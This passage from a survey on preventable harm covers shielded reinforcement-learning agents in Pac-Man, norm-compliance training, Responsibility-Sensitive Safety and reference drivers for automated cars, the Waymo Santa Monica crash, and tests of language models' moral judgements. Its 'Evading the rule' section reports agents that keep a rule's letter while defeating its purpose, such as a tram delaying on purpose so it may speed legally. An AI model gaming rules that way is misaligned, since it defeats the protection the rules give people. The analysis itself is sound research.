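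The supervisor also needs rules about what counts as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, because the ghost might go elsewhere.

Neufeld and colleagues trained a policy on 250 games, with no rule against eating ghosts, and tested it on 1,000 games under each set of rules:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
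|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| **Vegan** | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| **Vegetarian** | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| **Vegan, and never eat a power pellet** | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| **Vegan, and never go near a power pellet** | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan rule cut ghost-eating by about 98% without affecting how often the agent won. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and the search for a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

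The supervisor's log shows that in almost all of the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost closing in on each side. In one, a single ghost had trapped it in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these two kinds of position are the only ones in which the vegan agent has no compliant action. Such positions lie inside the attractor for eating a ghost. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it lets Pac-Man walk into them.

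The last two rows of the table show attempts to fix this by hand. A ban on power pellets makes the vegan rule easy to keep, because a ghost that is never scared cannot be eaten. But the agent then plays badly. Its policy was learned without the ban, so it still ranks the blocked direction first. Its second choice is sometimes to stand still, and the agent may stay there until a ghost eats it. (In the last row the agent could not have won, because some of the food is near the power pellets.) Supervising a finished policy therefore works well only when the rules seldom block what it has learned to do.

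### Training an agent to comply

Much of the later work applies the rules during training, so that the agent can learn to avoid violations several moves in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide which actions to punish. The supervisor's logic can be replaced. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with answer set programming and tests it on the same kind of Pac-Man game. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) instead checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and then modifies its policy until it meets them.

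Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, attach to each rule a small automaton that tracks the game and imposes a penalty whenever the agent breaks the rule. Rewarding compliance instead would give the agent an incentive to prolong the game, because an agent counts as complying with a rule, and so earns rewards, even while the rule does not apply. Penalising violations removes this incentive. The method resembles Anderson's reduction in that it attaches a penalty to each violation.

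The sizes of the penalties matter when rules conflict. An earlier method calculated the exact penalties needed to enforce a strict ranking of rules, but it used up to 256 GB of memory for two rules in a fairly small environment. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, search for suitable penalties by trial and error instead, and train neural networks with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. They use a smaller Pac-Man maze and add a "hungry" rule, which requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Each result is an average over 20 separately trained policies, with 10,000 games for each:

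| Rules | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke the hungry rule | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% |
| | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| **Vegan** | DQN | 0.009 | not in force | 93% |
| | PPO | 0.005 | not in force | 89% |
| **Vegan and hungry** | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |

With the vegan rule alone, violations almost disappear. The two mazes differ, so the figures do not prove that training beats supervision, but the agents clearly learned to avoid most positions that would have forced them to eat a ghost. When both rules apply, no agent can follow them both. The hungry rule has priority, so an ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. PPO comes close to this, while DQN often breaks the rule and also loses its ability to win.

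Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also argue against ranking rules strictly. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car never leaves the garage, just as under a strict shield. They therefore give higher-ranking rules more weight, but not absolute priority. In one set of experiments, moving closer to a strict ranking improved compliance with the top rule only marginally and made violations of the lower one much more frequent. However, this weighting doesn't guarantee compliance with any rule, including the most important one.

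### Not causing harm and stepping in to prevent it

In Pac-Man, the agent breaks the vegan rule only through its own actions. But many harms begin without the agent, which then has to decide whether to intervene. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) studies both kinds of harm in one scenario. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people on the bridge, it may knock them into the river. People also fall in by accident, and they drown after a short time unless the robot rescues them.

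Dargasz treats these as different types of duty. Not pushing anyone is a *constraint* on whatever the robot is doing, and a shield can enforce it by blocking moves that would violate it. Rescuing someone is a *task* that needs a policy trained for the purpose, because the robot has to put its delivery aside, find the person and get there in time.

In a safety game, one shield cannot easily both stop a robot from pushing people into a river and make it rescue those who fall in. If the bad state is "the robot pushes somebody in", the shield only has to block a few moves on the bridge. If it is "somebody drowns", pushing and failing to rescue count equally. But a person might fall in at any moment, so every position too far from the river for a timely rescue may belong to the attractor. The shield would then keep the robot on the bank, and it could never deliver a package to a distant address.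 Treating rescue as a task that begins when somebody falls in avoids this result, but the robot will sometimes be too far away to help.

The robot works out its duties from reasons. Following Horty, Dargasz represents a reason as a default rule, such as "if there is a person in the water, rescue them", and adds an order of priority for cases where two duties conflict. The robot learns the rules and their order from a "moral judge". Suppose it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about drowning. The judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rule. Working from reasons makes the robot's conduct easier to explain than that of a robot trained on rewards alone. Because it learns of a duty by failing in it, it has to be trained in simulation.

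In Dargasz's first experiments, a prototype learned the rules from feedback and then acted on them. The evidence comes only from simulated bridge worlds, with a simple program as the judge. Human judges would disagree with one another more often. A fixed order of priority is also crude. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue higher, and so pushes one person off the bridge to reach another in the water, is arguably reasoning soundly. But the person it pushed now needs rescuing too, and the ranking doesn't account for how likely either person is to survive.

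### Evading the rule

An agent can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is running late. A learning agent rewarded for carrying passengers might wait at a busy stop until it is late, pick up more people, and then speed legally. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this **norm avoidance** in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* and compare several ways to prevent it. It resembles the case of the debtor who gambled away his money, except that the tram has broken no rule and so needs no excuse.

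Neufeld and colleagues may have seen a mild form of it in their first Pac-Man experiments. The vegan rule forbade eating ghosts, but in one version an agent that had eaten one ghost was allowed to eat as many more as it liked. Over 1,000 games, that agent broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. The agent without the permission ate 43, all of them violations. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards taught the agent to get into positions where the first violation was unavoidable. However, the total of 97 mostly reflects the permission itself, and the rise in violations from 43 to 55 is small enough to be chance.

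Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a definition. An agent that acts against a rule while an exception is in force is avoiding the norm unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something else triggered the exception, and the agent could not reach its goal in a way that complied with the rule.
- The agent triggered the exception itself while pursuing a legitimate goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal without triggering it.

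(As printed, the definition requires both excuses to hold. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would then be at fault. Alcaraz's explanation better fits the weaker reading, in which either excuse is enough.) The agent counts as having triggered the exception if another available action was less likely to trigger it. This definition has the same form as the one for responsibility for failing to minimise a risk, but it replaces the harm with the loss of a rule's protection.

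Alcaraz then proposes three priority orders for a learning agent. The simplest puts avoiding violations first, then not exploiting exceptions the agent itself triggered, then reward. This stops the tram from waiting on purpose, but a car can still drive on the pavement instead of taking an available detour when an obstacle blocks the road, because the car did not put the obstacle there. The second order therefore adds a preference for reaching goals by the most compliant route, which makes the car take the detour.

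The third order deals with good deeds that happen to trigger an exception. In Alcaraz's example, a household may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool. A household agent uses less because it is giving energy to its neighbours. Under the second order it may not buy from the grid, since it triggered the exception itself. The third order allows it to, because helping the neighbours was one of its goals. But the only test is whether the action served a legitimate goal, so the order also allows the purchase when helping the neighbours is a pretext. Alcaraz replies in effect that artificial agents have no insincere intentions, but this is less reassuring for an agent that can learn that helping others triggers an exception that benefits it.

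The six benchmark cases are tiny and deterministic, so they test the definitions more than the technology. Part of the problem also comes from how designers define bad states. If a state is bad only when a rule is broken, a shield will not block a legal route to the same damage. The agent gains nothing by triggering an exception if a state is instead bad whenever somebody gets hurt. This second definition helps with a speed limit, which exists to prevent crashes, but less with rules that share out energy, where no single outcome is the harm.

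### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee from a safety game holds for its graph, which may leave something out. Suppose drug 2 can also cause a severe reaction, so that E2 has a third move, to A3. E2 then joins the attractor. Both moves from A1 now lead into the attractor, so A1 joins it too, and the death was never avoidable. A shield that uses the old graph still directs the system to drug 2 as though it were safe, and an investigator who uses the old graph blames the system for a death it could not have ruled out.

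Suppose instead that a second antidote works on severe reactions, which adds a move from A3 to Safe. The attractor shrinks to Bad and E3. Using the old graph now leads to the opposite mistakes. The shield blocks drug 1 unnecessarily, and the investigator clears a system that did nothing at A3 when it could have saved the patient.

| The model leaves out | Effect on a shield | Effect on a verdict |
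|---|---|---|
| **something the environment can do** | allows dangerous moves | harm may seem preventable when it was not |
| **something the agent can do** | blocks safe moves | harm may seem unpreventable when it was preventable |

An error of the first kind occurred in an early Pac-Man test, when the vegetarian agent broke its rule by accidentally eating a blue ghost. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared after Pac-Man had moved but before determining which of them ate the other, and the supervisor's rules did not cover that order of events. Neufeld and colleagues were able to add a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such positions only because the log had recorded the accident.

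A correct graph does not help an agent that mistakes which state it is in. The Pac-Man supervisor receives the exact positions of the ghosts, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that in more complex settings its reasoning will be only as accurate as the agent's perception. The agents that learn from penalties do not need an explicit graph, but they still need correct labels for what is happening. What they learn in a simulator may also fail where the world behaves differently.

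Checking the graph against logs catches some of these errors. If a log contains a move that the graph does not, the graph is wrong, and any verdict based on it should be rechecked. Finding no such move is much weaker evidence that the graph is right, because logs can miss rare moves. If drug 2 causes a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000, the records of the first 1,000 patients will probably contain no such reaction.

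## Judging preventability in automated driving

On a road, the states of a safety game are mostly speeds and distances, which a car's sensors record. Engineers can therefore often calculate whether a collision was avoidable, provided they agree on how fast the driver reacts, how hard the car brakes and what other road users might do.

### Stopping distance

A car that travels at speed *v*, takes ρ seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b* stops after a distance of

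*d* = *v*ρ + *v*²/2*b*

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and can brake at 7.5 m/s². An automated system reacts in 0.5 s and a human driver in 1.15 s. A pedestrian is standing in the road, and the car has no room to swerve.

| | System | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance covered before braking** | 7.5 m | 17.25 m |
| **Distance covered while braking** | 15 m | 15 m |
| **Stopping distance** | 22.5 m | 32.25 m |
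| **Pedestrian 25 m ahead** | stops in time | hits her at 10.4 m/s |
| **Pedestrian 20 m ahead** | hits her at 6.1 m/s | hits her at 13.6 m/s |

If the pedestrian is *D* metres away and the car starts braking before it reaches her but cannot stop in time, it hits her at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*b*(*D* − *v*ρ)).

The attractor here is every combination of speed and distance where the pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance. At 25 m, the system can avoid the collision but the driver cannot. At 20 m, neither can avoid it, although the system can still keep the impact speed to 10 m/s or less.

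Whether the driver can stop within 25 m depends on the speed chosen earlier. From 12 m/s the same driver needs 23.4 m and stops in time. The collision was therefore preventable when the driver chose a speed, but no longer preventable once the pedestrian came into view.

Regulators often ask whether a competent human in the system's place would have avoided the collision. They answer this using a **reference driver**, a model of such a human with a fixed reaction time and braking rate. The collisions this driver could avoid can differ from those the system could avoid. Suppose a software fault delays the system's reaction to 1.2 s, and it hits a pedestrian 25 m ahead. Without the fault it would have stopped in time, but a reference driver who reacts in 1.15 s would also have hit her, so the system passes a test that uses only the reference driver.

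### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike a standing pedestrian, other drivers make choices, and a car that had to guarantee safety against everything they might do would stay off the road, as it would under a strict shield. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore lets a car assume that other road users behave within reasonable limits.

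Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, present their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as an interpretation of the duty of care, the civil-law principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They also wanted an alternative to judging cars' safety by miles driven. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take some 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after every software change.

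RSS formalises five rules:

1. Keep far enough back not to run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others have not yielded it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the model defines a safe distance between a rear car at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and a front car at speed *v*<sub>f</sub>:

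*d*<sub>min</sub> = max{0, *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/2*b*<sub>min</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/2*b*<sub>max</sub>}

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its reaction time ρ if it accelerates at the highest permitted rate, *a*. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, if it brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub>, the minimum braking required of it. The last is the front car's braking distance at *b*<sub>max</sub>, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for.

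Suppose both cars are going 15 m/s, with *a* = 2, *b*<sub>min</sub> = 7.5 and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 10 m/s². A rear car that reacts in 0.5 s needs a gap of 13.6 m, and one that reacts in 1.15 s needs 27.3 m. If the front car could stop instantly, its braking distance (the last term) would be zero, and even a rear car that reacts in 0.5 s would need 24.8 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because a higher *b*<sub>max</sub> covers more emergencies but makes traffic flow worse.

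When the gap falls below the safe distance, the situation becomes *dangerous* and the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during its reaction time, and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again. This prevents a collision because the gap was still just sufficient when the danger began. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous again, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one, provided that the front car stays within its limits and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of the model with a theorem prover and also turns the model into code for testing cars in simulation.

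RSS treats sideways movement the same way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and one that closes in from behind has to brake.

Under RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. This differs from counterfactual responsibility. If the front car brakes harder than *b*<sub>max</sub> and the rear car hits it, the rear driver is not responsible, even though they could have prevented the crash by leaving a larger gap. The RSS guarantee depends on other people's conduct, like the norm-dependent abilities that Naumov and Zhang define.

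If everybody makes the proper response, no collisions occur. When somebody doesn't, responsibility can be hard to assign. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The rear car cannot stop or swerve, and hits the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not hold the rear car responsible, because it could assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. They leave open whether the front car is to blame, so the crash may fall into a responsibility gap, because the front car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

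### Hidden pedestrians

RSS also covers pedestrians, who have priority on a typical residential street. A car there must be able to stop before it reaches any place where a pedestrian might be. If a pedestrian is standing still, reacts in 0.5 s, and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the car must keep at least 0.5 m away. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of 15 m, but the same parameters give only about 5 m.

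RSS requires a car to allow for hidden people, such as a child behind a parked car, who might move at any speed up to a stated limit. If the child exceeds that limit, the driver is not responsible under RSS.

The assumed limit on a pedestrian's speed can decide whether a collision counts as preventable. Suppose 1.5 m of open road separates a parked SUV from the path of a passing car. A child who walks out at 1 m/s reaches that path in 1.5 s. A car that reacts in 0.5 s has one second left to brake, enough to stop from 7.5 m/s, or about 17 mph. But a child who runs out at 3 m/s gets there in 0.5 s, before the car has begun to brake. No moving car can then be guaranteed to stop before she reaches its path, so it would have to steer wider or wait until it can see behind the SUV.

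If a regulator requires cars to allow only for pedestrians moving at walking pace, cars can pass at 17 mph and are cleared if a child runs out. Requiring them to allow for running pace keeps cars out of many narrow streets. The paper doesn't specify the maximum pedestrian speed that cars must allow for, but lets it vary by location, so it could be higher outside a school at drop-off time than on a country road.

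### Translating the rules into deontic logic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state their rules in the mathematics of motion, which does not show what else the rules imply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translate several of them into a deontic STIT logic based on Horty's dominance ought. Let *r* mean "car *a* hits the car in front", and let [*a*]φ mean that what *a* does guarantees φ. The first rule then has two possible translations:

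- O[*a*]¬*r*: the car ought to guarantee that it does not hit the car in front.
- O[*a*]¬S<sub>a</sub>*r*: the car ought to guarantee that it does not deliberately see to such a collision.

If a collision becomes inevitable, the first duty disappears, while the second remains and the car fulfils it trivially. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas count the disappearance of the first duty as an advantage, since the car's goals update automatically. For an investigator it is a drawback, because a car whose own actions left it unable to stop no longer has that duty. The survey *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) lists the inability to express duties that nobody can fulfil among the logic's flaws.

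The third rule proved difficult to translate. Let *p* mean that the car proceeds through a junction and *g* that everyone else has given way to it. The obvious translation is that the car ought to ensure ¬*p* ∨ *g*. But if the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, ¬*p* is impossible, so the car would have to ensure *g* by making everyone else give way, which it cannot control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the formula with ¬*g* → ¬*p*, "if others have not given way, the car does not proceed". If → is the ordinary material conditional, however, this is logically equivalent to the formula they rejected, so the sliding car still has the same unreasonable duty.

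They also point out that traffic stops if every car merely refrains from taking the right of way, so they add a duty of the whole group to let somebody go first.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly criticise how RSS treats accidents between other cars. RSS considers a car's relation to every other road user separately, which keeps the calculations fast and prevents conflicting instructions. If a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, it may cause the driver behind to brake, and a third car may then hit the second. Under RSS, the first car is not responsible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret this as permission not to refrain from seeing to the accident, and in STIT logic not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it. They conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents.

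The conclusion is fair, but the proof does not cover everything in the example. Seeing to an accident requires an action that guarantees it, and erratic braking does not guarantee an accident, since the drivers behind may still keep their distance. A probabilistic test, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's increase in risk, would fit the complaint better.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the fourth and fifth rules, which cover limited visibility and avoidable accidents, because they consider them too vague to formalise. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically. These two rules matter most when a child runs out from behind a parked car.

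### Checking a highway controller

Translation into logic also lets software check which duties a given controller has. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model the controller as a graph and give each transition a number for how desirable it is. For each action, their program finds the best and worst totals that could follow. It then identifies the optimal actions and checks whether all of them guarantee the outcome in question.

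They tested a published controller that merges onto a highway, cruises and exits. Its designer had proved that no collisions occur if every car uses it. In the new model, other cars may behave recklessly, so a collision can follow from almost every state. The program therefore found no duty to avoid collisions forever, or even at the next step, except after the car had safely given up trying to enter the highway. Considering only collision-free futures didn't help, because the car still could not guarantee such a future alone.

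A second version of the model assumes that other cars mostly avoid collisions. The controller then has a duty to avoid a collision at the next step when it merges only if the numbers strongly favour yielding. When the researchers changed the numbers to favour not yielding, the program reported that the car was permitted to merge aggressively and no longer had a duty to avoid a collision. The check therefore shows which duties follow from the designer's priorities, and those duties will be bad if the priorities are.

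The printed algorithm also misses some duties. It discards an action only if another action's worst result is strictly better than its own best result. In the game with the car and the pedestrian, braking always scores 1 and continuing scores 1 or 0. The worst result of braking ties with the best result of continuing, so the algorithm keeps both actions and finds no duty to brake. Braking dominates continuing under Horty's definition, so the duty exists.

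### Reference drivers in regulation

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane on a highway. It entered into force on January 22, 2021, and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The regulation requires an active system to avoid any reasonably preventable collision. It offers reference drivers as guidance on which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, when the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or when the car ahead brakes.

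One of these drivers takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and then 0.75 s to start braking, for the total of 1.15 s used in the earlier example. Braking then takes 0.6 s to build up to 0.774g, or about 7.6 m/s². At 15 m/s, this build-up adds about 4 m to the stopping distance. If this driver avoids a simulated collision, the system must avoid it too.

The regulation also sets minimum following distances. In the EU's version, as Lexploria reproduces it, a car must stay 1.5 s behind the one in front at 50 km/h and 1.6 s at 60 km/h, with proportionate values in between. At 15 m/s this comes to 23.1 m. A fast system that follows RSS with the parameters above could drive almost 10 m closer, so a car can meet the RSS definition of safe following and still break the regulation.

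The choice of reference driver affects how many collisions count as preventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the regulation's two original models with RSS and with a new one, the Fuzzy Safety Model. The first three either do nothing or brake hard. The new model also slows down gently when it anticipates a risk, as defensive drivers do. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable, and the new model classified scenarios best when checked against real traffic data. The researchers had developed this model themselves, so an independent check would carry more weight. The model nevertheless became part of a proposal to amend the regulation.

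The stopping-distance example shows why anticipation has this effect. A driver who slows at a comfortable 2 m/s² for 1.5 s goes from 15 to 12 m/s, and can then stop for a pedestrian 25 m ahead. The collision is therefore preventable, and the system must avoid it, if the reference driver anticipates, but it is unpreventable and so permitted if the reference driver only reacts.

European approval rules require lane keeping systems to comply with Regulation 157, while Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", but it does not specify a reaction time for such drivers.

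*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean performing well in critical situations. A driver model can have one quality without the other, as a driver with quick reflexes may still approach a blind corner too fast. The survey also warns that a reference driver who is too careful would make automated cars too slow to be useful. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that tests in simulation mostly measure whether the car avoids collisions. They propose judging its driving behaviour as a whole, both in tests and in service, which would also cover careless driving that happens not to cause a collision.

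### The Santa Monica collision

None of the three situations in Regulation 157 resembles the crash in Santa Monica, where a girl ran out from behind an SUV, so the regulation would not have settled the case even if it had applied in California. Waymo instead supplied its own reference driver, claiming that an attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, whereas its car hit her at under 6 mph. The Robot Report objected that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

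Part of Waymo's comparison can still be checked with arithmetic. If both drivers brake at 7.5 m/s² from 17 mph, the car slows to 6 mph in 3.4 m and the human slows to 14 mph in 1.2 m. The human therefore starts braking 2.1 m later, which takes just under 0.3 s at that speed. Waymo is in effect claiming that its car reacts about 0.3 s faster than an attentive human, which is plausible.

The same figures show how much approach speed matters, since a car braking this hard needs only another 0.5 m to stop from 6 mph. If the car took 0.5 s to react, it was about 7.2 m from the point of impact when the girl came into view. The next table compares three drivers from that position. It uses assumed reaction times and braking, so it is an illustration, not a reconstruction.

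| Driver | Impact speed from 17 mph | Highest speed from which the driver stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo's car (0.5 s)** | 6 mph | 16.3 mph |
| **Waymo's modelled human (0.78 s)** | 14 mph | 13.5 mph |
| **Reference driver from Regulation 157 (1.15 s)** | 17 mph | 10.9 mph |

On these assumptions, the human driver in Waymo's comparison is not unusually slow to react. The driver from Regulation 157 has not begun to brake by the moment of impact. But Waymo's car would have stopped in time if its approach speed had been lower by less than 1 mph, and the modelled human would have stopped in time from 13 mph. The modelled human hits the girl only because the model starts from the speed set by Waymo's software.

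NHTSA's defects office planned to examine that choice by looking at how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). NHTSA also reported that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* describes the issue as whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there, whatever the posted limit. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash.

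### Setting the benchmark

A company that picks its own reference driver after a crash can choose the reaction time, the braking rate and the starting moment, and each choice can change whether the crash is judged preventable. Waymo cites peer review of the model, but that review covers the method and not necessarily how the company applies it to a particular crash. An investigator needs the car's sensor data and the model's inputs to repeat the calculation with other values.

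Manufacturers also try to influence the official benchmarks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a July 2021 submission in which OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, raised concerns about a proposed performance model. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* sets out Japanese carmakers' own method for defining a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers' involvement is useful because they know what brakes and sensors can do. But they benefit from a reference driver who reacts more slowly, because more collisions then count as unpreventable, and the people their cars might hit have no comparable association.

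This is a good reason for a public authority to set the parameters before any crash happens, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work in the industry, recommend. Authorities can still disagree about what a rule means. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal that a UN working party approved with amendments, would require a country's approval authority to consult the other countries concerned about its interpretation of the regulation at least 30 days before it approves a system.

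A human benchmark should also not be the only test, because an automated system may react faster than any person and see in every direction at once. If it fails to use those abilities, the victim suffers a harm that the system could have prevented, even if no human could have. Investigators can report separately whether the system met the minimum standard set by the reference driver and whether it could have prevented the harm with its own abilities.

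The main objection to counting a driver's earlier choice of speed is that driving slower would have prevented almost any collision, so almost every driver would seem at fault in hindsight. Investigators can limit this bias by considering only what the driver could have known when choosing the speed. In the Santa Monica case, that may have included the time of day, the school, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars, all of which made a hidden child more likely than on an ordinary street.

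Investigators can also consider how much delay slowing down would have caused. Covering 100 m takes about 9 s longer at 10 mph than at 17 mph. That delay is minor outside a school at drop-off time, but the same reduction on every street with parked cars would make the service much slower. A speed rule for places like the school could therefore be strict without requiring cars to crawl everywhere, and an investigator could test compliance from the car's log without modelling a human driver.

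## Language models' judgements about avoidable harm

People also ask language models to judge conduct that no sensor recorded. The model then has only a few sentences of description rather than a car's log, and readers cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it depended on what the agent could have done. A verdict against a driver may depend on the options the driver had, how badly somebody was hurt, or the word "reckless" in the description.

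Researchers separate these possibilities with matched stories that differ in only one fact. If the judgement changes, either that fact or its wording caused the change.

### Eight versions of one story

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write stories to fit a fixed causal structure. In one of them an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will improve its facilities but deprive residents of it for a while. The stories vary three factors:

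- **Inevitability.** Either the residents keep their park if Noor holds back, or they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction work.
- **Act or omission.** Noor renovates the park herself, or she fails to stop a colleague from doing so.
- **Means or side effect.** The loss of the park is necessary for the improvement, or merely accompanies it.

Every combination gives eight versions. If the harm is the residents' loss of the park, the test for preventability depends only on the first factor:

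| | Loss depends on Noor | Loss happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Noor renovates** | preventable by Noor | not preventable by Noor |
| **Noor lets her colleague renovate** | preventable by Noor | not preventable by Noor |

The sentence that makes the loss inevitable also says that the city wants the work done, which weakens the design. A reader might excuse Noor because the authorities are on her side. A storm that closes the park would make the loss inevitable without implying official approval. Fränken and colleagues point out that readers may also assume somebody else would take the job if Noor declined it, in which case the harm seems inevitable in both versions.

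*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a story from a different point of view changes models' verdicts even when the moral conflict stays the same. Both versions should therefore have the same narrator, and testers should check that making the harm inevitable changes verdicts more than rewording that keeps the facts the same.

It also matters which judgement a study asks for. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests responsibility and blame separately, because an excuse can reduce blame without changing responsibility. Fränken and colleagues ask instead whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. A model could reasonably judge that an act was impermissible but that the harm was not preventable.

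Noor's story also can't separate a test for a guarantee from a test for difference-making, because both give the same answer in every cell. The chemical plant's committee would be a better example. Suppose Kim votes for the defective valve, Lee against and Max for. Max's vote made the difference to the injury whether the ballot was secret or open, but he could have guaranteed safety only if the vote was open and he voted last. A model that rates him the same in both versions is probably responding to difference-making. Max also learns the other votes in the open version, so a third version is needed in which he votes last without having heard them.

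### Results for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 stories about whether an act was morally permissible and 144 about what caused an outcome, all from published psychology experiments. They obtained 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people online. They measured the effect of inevitability as the average rate of "permissible" answers for stories with inevitable harm minus the average rate for stories with avoidable harm.

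ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 judged harmful acts much more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and the difference was larger than in the other models tested. Changing the prompting method had little effect on this difference. None of the models showed a clear preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means, although people generally do.

These averages are weaker evidence than matched pairs. The 62 stories come from four papers and differ in many ways, so if the inevitable harms also tended to involve less physical force, the difference between the averages would reflect both inevitability and force. Overall agreement with people was also poor. When Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous, GPT-4 matched the human verdict on 42% of the moral stories. People's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would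 have matched 47%.

Fränken and colleagues generated 50 scenarios with 400 versions in all and tested 10 of them, using only mild harms because severe ones can drown out other effects. A hundred people rated 16 items each, which gave 20 ratings per item. The table shows the differences in their average ratings, with 95% credible intervals:

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
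| **Avoidable minus inevitable** | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| **Means minus side effect** | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| **Act minus omission** | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Inevitability had the largest effect on both ratings, though Fränken and colleagues describe all the effects as rather weak. They report no credible effect of acting rather than omitting to act, but their own figures show a small one on permissibility. Acts were rated slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of what they predicted.

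GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 followed the same pattern on the same ten scenarios, rating acts less permissible and the harm more intended when the harm was avoidable. The intention ratings are less informative because they were often neutral or the lowest possible.

### What tests from 2026 vary

Both models are long out of date. The main tests from 2026 vary factors other than inevitability, but they address related questions, such as whether a model gives weight to harm that an act would prevent.

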